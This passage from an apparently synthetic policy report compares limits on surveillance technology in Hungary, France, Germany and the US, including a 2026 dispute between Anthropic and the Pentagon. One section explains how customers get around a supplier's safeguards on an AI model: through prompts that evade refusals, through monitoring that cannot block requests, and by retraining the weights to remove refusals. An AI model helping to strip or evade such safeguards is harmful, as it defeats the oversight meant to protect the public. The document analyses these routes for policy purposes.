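Both governments had two-thirds majorities, so a lack of votes doesn't explain the difference. In July, Magyar's government used its majority to pass a long constitutional amendment that removed the president and changed the rules for the Constitutional Court. Tisza had not promised to restrict facial recognition. Hegyi found only general commitments in its programme, such as listening to people's opinions.

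Outside pressure is a better explanation. Magyar justified the October changes as bringing Hungary into line with EU law, and he needed the Commission to release billions of euros in frozen funds. A court had ruled against the child protection law, but no court had ruled on the facial recognition changes. Once the march was lawful again, the people affected by the search power were also less visible, because someone whose face the institute has searched for may never find out, while the marchers in Budapest knew that the police had banned their event.

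The government took office in May 2026 with sixteen years of legislation to review, so it is early to judge it. The public consultation the organisations wanted, on which offences are serious enough to justify facial recognition, also takes time. But they asked parliament to restore the old limit first, which would have needed little more than putting the deleted words back.

Even a full return to the 2024 law would leave the register in place, and a later majority could widen its use again just as quickly. Deleting the profiles would add little delay, because the state would still need the photographs for passports and driving licences and could soon make the profiles again. Hegyi would instead narrow the permitted use, so that at demonstrations the police could identify only people who had committed violence. As long as parliament kept that limit, it would protect peaceful marchers better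 than the old one did.

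## An expiry date in France and a closed purpose in Germany

Hungary's old limit on facial recognition depended on a few words in a statute, which a majority deleted in two days. France and Germany both tried to set limits that would last longer. The French parliament put an end date on a new power to analyse camera pictures, so the power would lapse unless renewed. France has since moved that date from 2025 to 2030. The German parliament banned the use of motorway toll data for anything except collecting the toll, and that ban has survived several attempts to give the police access to the data.

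### What the Olympic law allowed

In May 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, France passed a law letting software analyse live pictures from street cameras and drones at sports, leisure and cultural events. The only permitted purpose was to prevent terrorism and serious threats to people's safety. A decree that August listed eight things the software could look for:

- an abandoned object
- a weapon
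- a person or vehicle going against the flow
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd surge
- a dangerously dense crowd
- a fire.

The software alerts an operator, who decides whether to send anyone. The law forbids facial recognition, any other biometric identification and automatic links to other databases. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for a month at most. The scheme was an experiment due to end on 31 March 2025.

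An end date has more effect in France than it would in Britain, where police rely on general common law powers to run new software on old cameras. The city of Nice tried something similar with cameras at school entrances. In its *Nice* ruling, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the law permits video surveillance in public spaces but not systematic, automatic analysis of the images. So when a French power to analyse them lapses, using the software becomes illegal, although the cameras can keep filming.

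The Conseil constitutionnel (Constitutional Council), which can strike down an act before it takes effect, accepted the experiment in May 2023. But it reasoned that software can extract far more information from the same pictures and so needs specific safeguards. It also required prefects to end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer applied.

### An inconclusive trial

An official committee evaluated the experiment, and the government website Vie publique published its report. The software's accuracy varied with the site, the position of the cameras and the kind of event. It was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas or moving against the flow, but less reliable at estimating crowd density. It did badly with abandoned objects. At the railway company SNCF, it raised 270 alerts, of which 62% were false and only 21 were useful.

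Even so, the results didn't lead parliament to drop the software. In February 2025 a report by the Sénat, the upper house, called them too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and gave several reasons to continue the trial. This is a weakness of expiry clauses that depend on an evaluation. Members who are unsure whether a system works can vote for more time without defending the system itself, and a short trial is more likely to leave them unsure.

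### How the end date moved

| When | What happened | End date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Olympic law started the experiment | 31 March 2025 |
| April 2025 | The Constitutional Council struck out an extension | Already passed |
| Early 2026 | A law for the 2030 Winter Games revived the experiment | 31 December 2027 |
| Summer 2026 | A security law called RIPOST extended it again | 31 December 2030 |

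Supporters of the software attached the first extension to a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck it out on 24 April 2025 because it had not even an indirect link to the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group, notes in a submission on another law. By then the end date had passed, so the power had lapsed without anyone repealing it. But the council had objected only to the choice of bill, so the government could try again with another.

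The next attempt was in the bill for the Winter Games in the French Alps. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, examined the bill together with the lessons of Paris. The member responsible for that part of the bill told the law committee that the Paris trial had been too short, but accepted a new end date before the 2030 Games because an experiment should not drag on, according to the committee's minutes.

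Within months the government wanted to extend the experiment until the end of 2030. The extension was no longer in the RIPOST bill, but a government amendment published by the Assemblée nationale restored it. Green members tried to keep the 2027 date in a proposal also published by the Assemblée, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked, but they failed. The experiment, which parliament had planned to last 22 months, is now due to last more than seven and a half years.

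RIPOST also widened where police can use the software. The final text, published by the Sénat, lets them use it to monitor buildings and other places open to the public that face a particular risk, even when no event is taking place. The interior minister lists these places. If the risk is permanent, an authorisation lasts as long as the permit for the cameras, normally five years. If the risk comes from exceptional circumstances, the authorisation lasts up to three months and is renewable.

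The Constitutional Council upheld most of RIPOST on 14 August 2026 but struck out several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026). It is unclear whether the longest authorisations survived. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), written after the ruling, mentions only the three-month ones. The group warns that repeated renewals could make the surveillance almost permanent. It notes that officials had already found enough risk to justify the software at Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. In September the list of places was still unpublished, and nobody knew whether the evaluation committee would continue.

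Other limits in the 2023 law have changed less than its expiry date. RIPOST kept the original purpose and the ban on facial recognition, which the EU's restrictions on real-time biometric identification also support. Negotiators from the two houses dropped a clause that would have let shops use similar software against theft, although the Assemblée nationale had previously approved a shop trial in a separate bill. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026) records a Senate bill, introduced in May, that may go further, as it would extend algorithmic video to general use.

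France has had several prime ministers since 2023 but only one president, Emmanuel Macron, so the rules haven't yet been tested under a president from another party. The next presidential election is in spring 2027. Under the previous end date, the winner's government would have needed a vote within months to keep the software running. It will now have that power for more than three years without needing a vote.

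The Conseil d'État also advises the government on bills. Before RIPOST passed, it warned in its *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026) that governments justify restrictions on freedom by citing exceptional circumstances or terrorism, then make them permanent or extend them in stages to other threats. It asked the government to review these measures together instead of adding to them one law at a time.

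### Facial recognition in software the police already had

The Olympic law's ban on facial recognition covered only the software in the experiment. French police also had BriefCam, an Israeli product that searches recorded video and can match faces. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that police had used BriefCam since 2015 and were actively using its facial recognition without proper control. If the report is right, police began using BriefCam under President François Hollande and continued under Macron, and neither government announced it.

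French law allows police to search a criminal records database for a face, but not to match faces with whatever software they own. The interior minister ordered an inspection, and *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Cornet and Baudry, 2024) examined how the police and the gendarmerie, a second national police force, used video analysis software. Official checks confirmed that police had used the facial recognition function outside the rules, but did not confirm the widespread use that Disclose had described.

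France's data protection authority, the CNIL, began its own investigation in December 2023. CNIL (2024) found no real-time use of analysis software by the police or gendarmerie. It accepted that they could analyse recorded footage in criminal investigations if they followed the code of criminal procedure and declared the software to the authority. The ministry had sent a declaration only after the Disclose report. It argued, in an answer to a member of parliament published by the Assemblée nationale, that the CNIL's receipt dated 15 December 2023 showed that its use of BriefCam met the legal requirements.

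The CNIL disagreed, and its *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) gave the ministry formal notice to comply, which is an order rather than a fine. Six communes also received notices, according to The Connexion's *French councils ‘broke rules’ on smart camera surveillance of public*.

The gendarmerie had already gone further than any declaration by suspending BriefCam three days after the Disclose report and uninstalling it while waiting for a clearer legal framework. Officers can't misuse software that has been removed from their computers, though the gendarmerie could reinstall it. For eight years, the rules had relied on the police to declare a tool that nobody outside the police knew they were using.

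### Why German police can't use the toll cameras

Germany has charged heavy lorries for using its motorways since 2005. Most lorries carry a device that works out the toll from their position. Gantries over the road photograph passing vehicles and read their plates to catch lorries that haven't paid. Cars pass under the same gantries, so the system could have recorded a large share of motorway traffic.

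Data protection commissioners saw this risk before the toll began. In a resolution published by Datenschutz MV, the data protection authority in one German state, they asked for a way to pay in advance without leaving personal data. They also wanted the operator to use the data only for billing and delete them as early as possible.

The government of Social Democrats and Greens under Gerhard Schröder wrote the bar on using toll data for other purposes into the toll act. According to a 2005 paper by the Bundestag's research service, the act allows officials to process and use the data "exclusively for the purposes of this act". The act's next sentence prohibits the transfer, use or seizure of the data "under other legal provisions".

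German investigators can normally seize almost anything that may serve as evidence, and in 2003 a court in Gummersbach allowed them access to toll data in a case about a stolen lorry. Parliament responded by adding the explicit ban on seizure. In 2006 a court in Magdeburg applied the ban and refused to let investigators seize toll data. Parliament kept the ban when a new toll act replaced the old one in 2011.

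This is still a rule on use, since the gantries keep reading plates. But the act also requires the operator to immediately delete the record of any vehicle that owes no toll, which includes nearly every car. A later government that lifted the bar would therefore get data on lorries but almost no history of where car drivers had been.

### Attempts to open the data

The first serious attempt to lift the restriction came soon after Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats took over the interior ministry in 2005, when the new minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, said his officials were drafting a law to do so. The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, objected in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that the Bundestag had approved the toll system only on condition that the data stayed closed to other uses. The German toll is a good example of Volokh's argument that a firm barrier can make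 modest surveillance easier to accept. Schäuble's plan did not become law.

Hans-Peter Friedrich, a later interior minister, raised the idea again during coalition talks in 2013, but the parties dropped it. A year later the federal criminal police wanted access to data from a planned toll on cars. The toll never started, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that it discriminated against foreign drivers.

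A murder in 2016 provided a much stronger argument for an exception. A lorry driver killed a woman who was jogging near Endingen, in the south-west. Austrian toll data later helped investigators identify him, but they could not use Germany's own. Politicians again called for an exception for the most serious crimes, but the bar stayed. Such a strict bar is hard to defend to a murder victim's family. A narrow exception requiring a judge's approval would reduce most lorry drivers' privacy only slightly, though later governments could widen it.

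The toll act has changed in other ways. A 2025 bill extended the exemption for some zero-emission vehicles and prepared a partly automated way of charging the toll, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2025). The Bundesgesetzblatt (2025), the official law gazette, published the amendments that December.

There is no sign that they opened the data to the police. In July 2026 an association of German hauliers was still lobbying for access to be extended to checks on *cabotage*, in which foreign lorries carry goods within Germany (BGL's *Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße* (2026)). If the association had to lobby even for these transport checks, parliament had probably not opened the data to criminal investigators in general. The bar has therefore lasted through three changes of chancellor, from Schröder to Merkel, Olaf Scholz and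 then Friedrich Merz.

### The police found other cameras

German police have built parts of a second network, which would leave the bar with little effect if it had the same reach as the toll gantries. Between 2008 and 2013 a lorry driver shot at hundreds of vehicles on German motorways. Federal investigators couldn't use the gantries, so they put their own number-plate cameras on several stretches of road, at extra expense, and found him by combining the records with phone data.

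The state of Brandenburg used a system called KESY to record and store the plates of all passing vehicles on some motorways. The system became widely known in 2019, when police used its records to search for a missing Berlin teenager. The state's data protection commissioner objected to the blanket recording. The restriction on toll data gave drivers on those roads little protection, because another public body was storing the same kind of information.

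The Federal Constitutional Court has limited police licence-plate checks in two main rulings. In 2008 it struck down laws in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein because they didn't define clearly enough why police could read the plates. It thought then that a check did not interfere with a driver's rights if the computer found no match and deleted the plate immediately. It changed its mind in December 2018, in cases about Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and Hesse. Every check now counts as an interference, even if it finds no match, so the police need a sufficient reason to run one and an important enough interest to protect.

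The court didn't prohibit plate checks, and in 2021 parliament authorised them nationwide for criminal investigations. Police may read plates temporarily and at particular places to find a suspect or a vehicle in a serious case. They must compare each plate with a watchlist straight away and delete it if it doesn't match. This gives investigators some of what they wanted from the toll cameras, but not a national record of past journeys.

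That difference may not last. In their 2025 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised to let police use plate readers in recording mode for criminal investigations. Such a law could give police much of the information the toll act keeps from them, without changing the act. The toll bar still protects the toll data themselves, but its protection against police tracking vehicles on motorways is weaker and depends on the other laws.

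France has moved faster in this direction. According to La Quadrature du Net, RIPOST extends the retention of plate data to one year and lets police consult the stored data outside a judicial investigation. Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026) describes the intelligence services' access to the data as effectively a new surveillance technique. For one of the law's vehicle-tracking experiments, a secret decree will set the search criteria and list the roads that have plate readers. The public will learn only whether the CNIL's opinion of the decree was favourable.

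### Why Germany's bar lasted longer

France usually renewed the surveillance power when its end date approached. Ministers could present each extension as continuing something parliament had already accepted, and could add new places in the same article. A German minister who wants toll data has to propose a new use and explain why parliament should break the condition on which it approved the system. If ministers do nothing, the French power eventually ends, while the German bar continues. The French power should therefore be fragile in principle, but the French interior ministry has had strong reasons to prepare a bill before each deadline, and German ministers have usually had other priorities.

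German constitutional law also makes it risky to open toll data broadly to other uses. Since its 1983 census ruling, the Constitutional Court has recognised people's right to decide what happens to their personal data, and the state needs a legal justification to use that data for a new purpose. But the constitution doesn't require a ban as strict as the toll act's. In 2016 the court accepted that police may reuse data if they could lawfully collect it again for the new purpose by similarly intrusive means. Parliament could probably open toll data for murder investigations, so the ban has lasted partly because successive majorities chose not to loosen it.

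The number of people who would gain from loosening a rule also affects whether it survives. Extending the French experiment helps the police, transport operators, cities, event organisers and the companies that sell the software. Opening German toll data would help investigators in a few cases involving lorries, and hauliers who want tougher checks on competitors. The police also have other ways to read plates. Pressure against the German bar has therefore been only occasional, so its survival is weaker evidence than it first appears. Germany has still done better than London, where police gained access to the plate cameras that enforce the congestion charge.

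Deletion reduces that pressure further. Once the toll operator has deleted a car's record, neither the police nor a later government can obtain it. Data that officials keep for administrative convenience are much easier to reuse. In June 2026 Rhein-Zeitung's *Kritik an Bußgeldstelle in RLP* (2026) reported that the traffic fines office in Rhineland-Palatinate had illegally reused speed-camera photographs that it had kept from closed cases.

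## Rules on how the US government may use general-purpose AI

Germany could protect its toll data with a short ban on every other use, because toll gantries serve only one purpose. A federal agency can use the same language model to draft letters, assess benefit claims or search intercepted messages, and a rule on its use has to cover all of these. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, White House instructions to agencies and the terms of at least one supplier, Anthropic, limited how the US government used AI. Trump could replace the instructions himself, but he needed Anthropic's agreement to change its terms.

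### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, sent them memo M-24-10 in March 2024, under President Biden. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to put a list of safeguards in place for *rights-impacting* and *safety-impacting* AI or stop using it, unless OMB granted an extension. AI fell into these categories if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights, access to services or safety.

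Trump took office seven weeks after the deadline. On 3 April 2025 his budget director, Vought (2025), replaced the memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo merges the two categories into *high-impact AI* and keeps nearly the same definition. Agencies must still stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, but the practices have changed.

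| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Kept |
| Impact assessment | Required, with advice not to use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Kept, but an official signs to accept the risk |
| Independent review | A separate requirement | Part of the impact assessment |
| Discrimination | Agencies test for disparities between groups and stop if they can't reduce the risk enough | No separate test, though assessments and monitoring must consider civil rights |
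| Telling people about a decision against them | Required | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Kept, "when appropriate" |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required where practicable, except in criminal and fraud investigations | Dropped, except in some pilots |
| Consulting affected communities | Required | Replaced by a way for users and the public to send feedback |

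The loss of notice also weakens the right to appeal. A person who loses a benefit can hardly challenge the AI's part in the decision if the agency never says it used AI, although other laws may require an explanation.

Both memos list uses that agencies must presume to be covered, including facial recognition by law enforcement and vehicle tracking in public places. Vought's list omits some uses on Young's, such as software said to detect emotions or lies and software that monitors students. The general definition could still cover these uses, but an official would have to decide that it did.

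It has also become easier to exempt a listed use. Under the 2024 memo, only an agency's chief AI officer could grant an exemption. The officer had to document a risk assessment first and tell OMB within 30 days. Now an "appropriate agency official" can grant one and notify the chief AI officer in writing. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. The current memo doesn't define "limited", and pilots can grow quickly, as Britain's immigration trial at one port did.

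MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the new memo as closely following the Biden guidance, which is fair for its overall structure. But the White House also wanted chief AI officers to act as "change agents and AI advocates", an awkward role for someone who has to decide whether to stop a project.

The replacement also gave agencies a new deadline of April 2026 to document the new practices, sixteen months after the first deadline. ICE's Mobile Fortify app seems to fall in the high-impact category, but agents had it about ten months before the new deadline. It is unclear how many agencies met that deadline. Agencies must publish summaries of any waivers and exemptions, so outsiders can check at least part of what they did.

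Much of the structure survived partly because Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to issue guidance of this kind. Agencies must also publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. A president therefore can't easily leave agencies without a memo, but the act lets OMB decide most of the content. Neither memo gives the public rights that they can enforce in court.

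This was an open revision. Vought's memo states that it rescinds the old one, and anyone can compare the two texts. The public cannot make such a comparison for the Department of Homeland Security's facial recognition directive, which has disappeared.

### The list of prohibited national security uses

Neither memo covers AI in *national security systems*, such as those for intelligence work or the command of troops. The Biden administration issued a separate framework for these in October 2024. It banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

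The October 2024 framework's status is unclear. Trump revoked the executive order that had led to it, but that doesn't automatically cancel the framework. Vought's memo refers agencies to other policies for national security systems and names several as examples, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but not the framework.

### The two limits that Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using special versions called Claude Gov in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The department's terms allowed offensive cyber operations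 and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

The department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, six months into Trump's term. The same administration therefore accepted the limits before it rejected them, which makes the dispute an imperfect test of what happens when governments change.

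That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

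Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for uses where a mistake could kill someone, an objection that better models could remove. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". The surveillance objection gets stronger as models improve, because a better model can draw more conclusions from the same data.

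The department's main reason was that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. He said the company's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack could reasonably object to having to make such a call.

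Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called his concerns "understandable", but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If he refused, the department would label Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a category for suppliers that could endanger its systems. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February.

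### The measures against the company

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the department soon ordered its staff to remove Claude from all its systems within 180 days.

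These measures affected much more than the disputed uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude and the Treasury stopped using it, although neither runs autonomous weapons. The measures also put financial pressure on Anthropic, and a supplier with less money might have given in. Anthropic told the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

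The government's later conduct makes its security argument less convincing. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here". By April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two statutes, according to Lawfare. One case went to Judge Rita Lin in California. The other, under a 2018 supply chain security law, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

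| Date (2026) | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin, California | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | Lin, California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the statute before her, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was relying instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

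The D.C. Circuit's majority saw the case as a contract dispute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the judges pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and to a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. They thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, and that the president and the secretary should be the ones to balance the risks.

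The two courts gave different weight to similar facts. According to Lin's order, the known refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also confirmed that he did not object to the overseas operation.

The central legal question is whether a supplier can be a security risk simply because it openly refuses to allow a particular use of its product. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He thinks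 Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the court's ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no sign of a decision by early December. Lin's ruling blocks the wider campaign against the company, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain.

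Even a complete victory in court would not bring the two limits back into military use, because the courts can protect a supplier from punishment for setting a rule but can't make the government buy from it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Lin's final order leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

### How a customer can escape a supplier's limits

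A supplier's usage policy is a private company's set of rules on how its model may be used. The policy's strength depends on where the model runs. Lin's order describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene, and makes customers agree to the usage policy.

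Claude Gov had much less of the second layer. Its monitoring software scored requests for risk but couldn't block them, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores or read the department's requests. Anthropic also couldn't change or shut down a model once the department was using it, so Michael's fear that the company might switch Claude off during a battle had little technical basis. The bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no way to check that the department was respecting them.

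| Who runs the model | What the supplier can do | How the customer can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier, on its own servers | Monitor requests, refuse them or close the account | Switch to another supplier |
| The customer, with a sealed copy | Go to court or withhold the next model | Break the contract without telling the supplier |
| The customer, with the *weights* (the numbers that make up the model) | Enforce a licence, if it learns of a breach | Retrain the model to remove its refusals |

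A model that the supplier has trained to refuse a task keeps that training on a classified network, where the supplier can see nothing. Training is therefore closer than the contract to a limit on capability, although users can sometimes get around a refusal with the right prompts, and a customer with the weights can remove it with further training.

Withholding the next model is a slower form of pressure. Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude the way a company updates ordinary software, so the department needs a new model for each improvement. A customer could keep using the old model for a forbidden purpose, but that model would fall further behind as better ones appeared.

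The government can get around all of these controls by switching supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was criticising a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss, which is a reason to treat his view with some caution. A safety layer could block requests if it ran on OpenAI's own servers, but if the department controlled it, its effect would depend on the department's restraint. Under Hegseth's January order, new contracts with any supplier should contain the "any lawful use" language.

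Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The brief shows some sympathy for the limits among staff at other suppliers, but it doesn't bind their employers.

### What "all lawful uses" leaves open

A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses also accepts future changes in the law. The contract permits new uses without renegotiation if Congress widens a surveillance power, and it stops permitting any use that Congress bans.

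The executive's reading of the law also matters, because officials usually decide what is lawful long before a judge does. For example, officials decided that old privacy assessments covered Mobile Fortify. A similar decision about a language model on a classified network would be harder to challenge, since the people affected might never learn of it. Some limits on the military are also internal policy. The Pentagon issued the directive on autonomous weapons, so a defense secretary who wanted more freedom could rewrite it and then rely on the same contract.

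Surveillance law also has the weakness Amodei raised. An agency may lawfully hold travel, payment and phone records on millions of people but have only enough analysts to study a few of them closely. A language model could summarise everybody's records, removing that practical limit without any change in the law, as face search does for stored street footage.

### Who should decide

Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs an AI company, so if suppliers decide which lawful policies the government may carry out, an election changes less than voters expect. People who like Anthropic's two limits may not like what other companies refuse. A supplier that disliked environmental rules or tax enforcement could withhold its model from a later government that had just won an election by promising them. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department, not private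 companies.

Limits that companies set are not especially durable either. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and a new chief executive could drop the remaining two without consulting the public.

However, a new administration can't repeal a contract term on its own. Trump's budget director needed only one memo to remove the right to choose a human decision-maker from the government's AI rules, but the two limits in Anthropic's terms led to months of negotiation, a public argument and two lawsuits. Those limits may not have prevented any surveillance, but they made the government state openly that it wanted no limits beyond the law. A company's refusal also leaves the government's legal powers unchanged and withholds only that company's help.

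The case for elected government justifies buying from another company, but not barring every military contractor from unrelated business with Anthropic. The department didn't need that ban to get a model without the two limits.

The balance would change if one company had a model that nobody else could match. Its refusal would then come close to a real veto, and the government would have a better case for compulsion, preferably under a law that Congress had debated. With several good suppliers, a refusal costs the government little but also protects the public little. Suppose each supplier would refuse a certain use with probability 0.5, independently of the others. A single supplier blocks the use half the time. With four suppliers, all of them have to refuse, and the chance of that is

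0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06

Congress could avoid this problem by putting the two limits in a statute. An "all lawful uses" clause would then exclude mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare in every supplier's contract, and a later president would need a vote in Congress to allow them again.

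## What the camera cases imply for regulating general-purpose AI

Lawmakers can regulate what people do with general-purpose AI, the most powerful models themselves, or the companies that build them. Rules on the use of AI, like those on the use of cameras, leave a working system in place for a later government. But a limit on capability is harder to design for a language model than for a camera, because the same model has many ordinary uses.

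### Uses, models or companies

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues for regulating uses of AI, on the grounds that a model only calculates numbers from other numbers and can't harm anyone until somebody uses it. Howard thinks no developer can make a general-purpose device safe, any more than a manufacturer can make a pen that won't write a blackmail note. He argues that a regulator who insists on safe models will therefore leave the public with only a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while a few companies keep the full models. People who want power will then try to steal those models, train their own or get jobs at the companies. Howard would instead regulate high-risk applications, hold those who misuse AI liable, and require anyone who connects it to sensitive infrastructure to disclose this. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) again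 advises legislators to write laws about systems instead of models.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add a practical reason in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page. The model has no access to that page, so the only sure way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as images of child sexual abuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of their points but argues that some other safety measures also work best inside the model.

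Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so keeping dangerous abilities away from the public would require increasingly intrusive controls. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software for similar reasons and later had to give up most of those restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend money on resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

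Like general-purpose AI, face-matching software lacks context, and it makes the same comparison whether the person on the watchlist is a missing child or a protester. A criminal has no say over an email scanner, which is a defence outside the AI model. But when the user is the government, the main outside defence is usually a rule on use, which that government may be able to change.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for regulating the most capable models, often called *frontier* models, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and copies can spread quickly. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement, possibly through licences. Developers would assess a model's risks before release and let outside experts examine it. *The Path for Federal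 Frontier AI Governance* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar case for government action. It adds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) objects both to laws about models and to laws about uses. Laws about models usually define which ones they cover by the amount of computation used in training, which can leave out capable small models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Laws about uses can cover far more than legislators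 intend. Under a Texas bill, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

They would instead regulate companies that spend heavily on advanced AI, for example $1 billion a year. American law already treats many financial firms this way, partly because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Such a law could also cover risks that don't come from any particular model, like an employee sabotaging safety systems. In March 2026 Ball again called for bank-like oversight of companies rather than products, according to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026). He has since joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover, to build a team working on frontier AI policy (The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

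The camera cases give some support to regulating companies. New Orleans restricted its police but not Project NOLA, which ran the live alerts. A law that applied to operators would have covered Project NOLA, but a law with a $1 billion threshold would not have. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave facial recognition out of their proposal.

### The European Union delayed its rules on use

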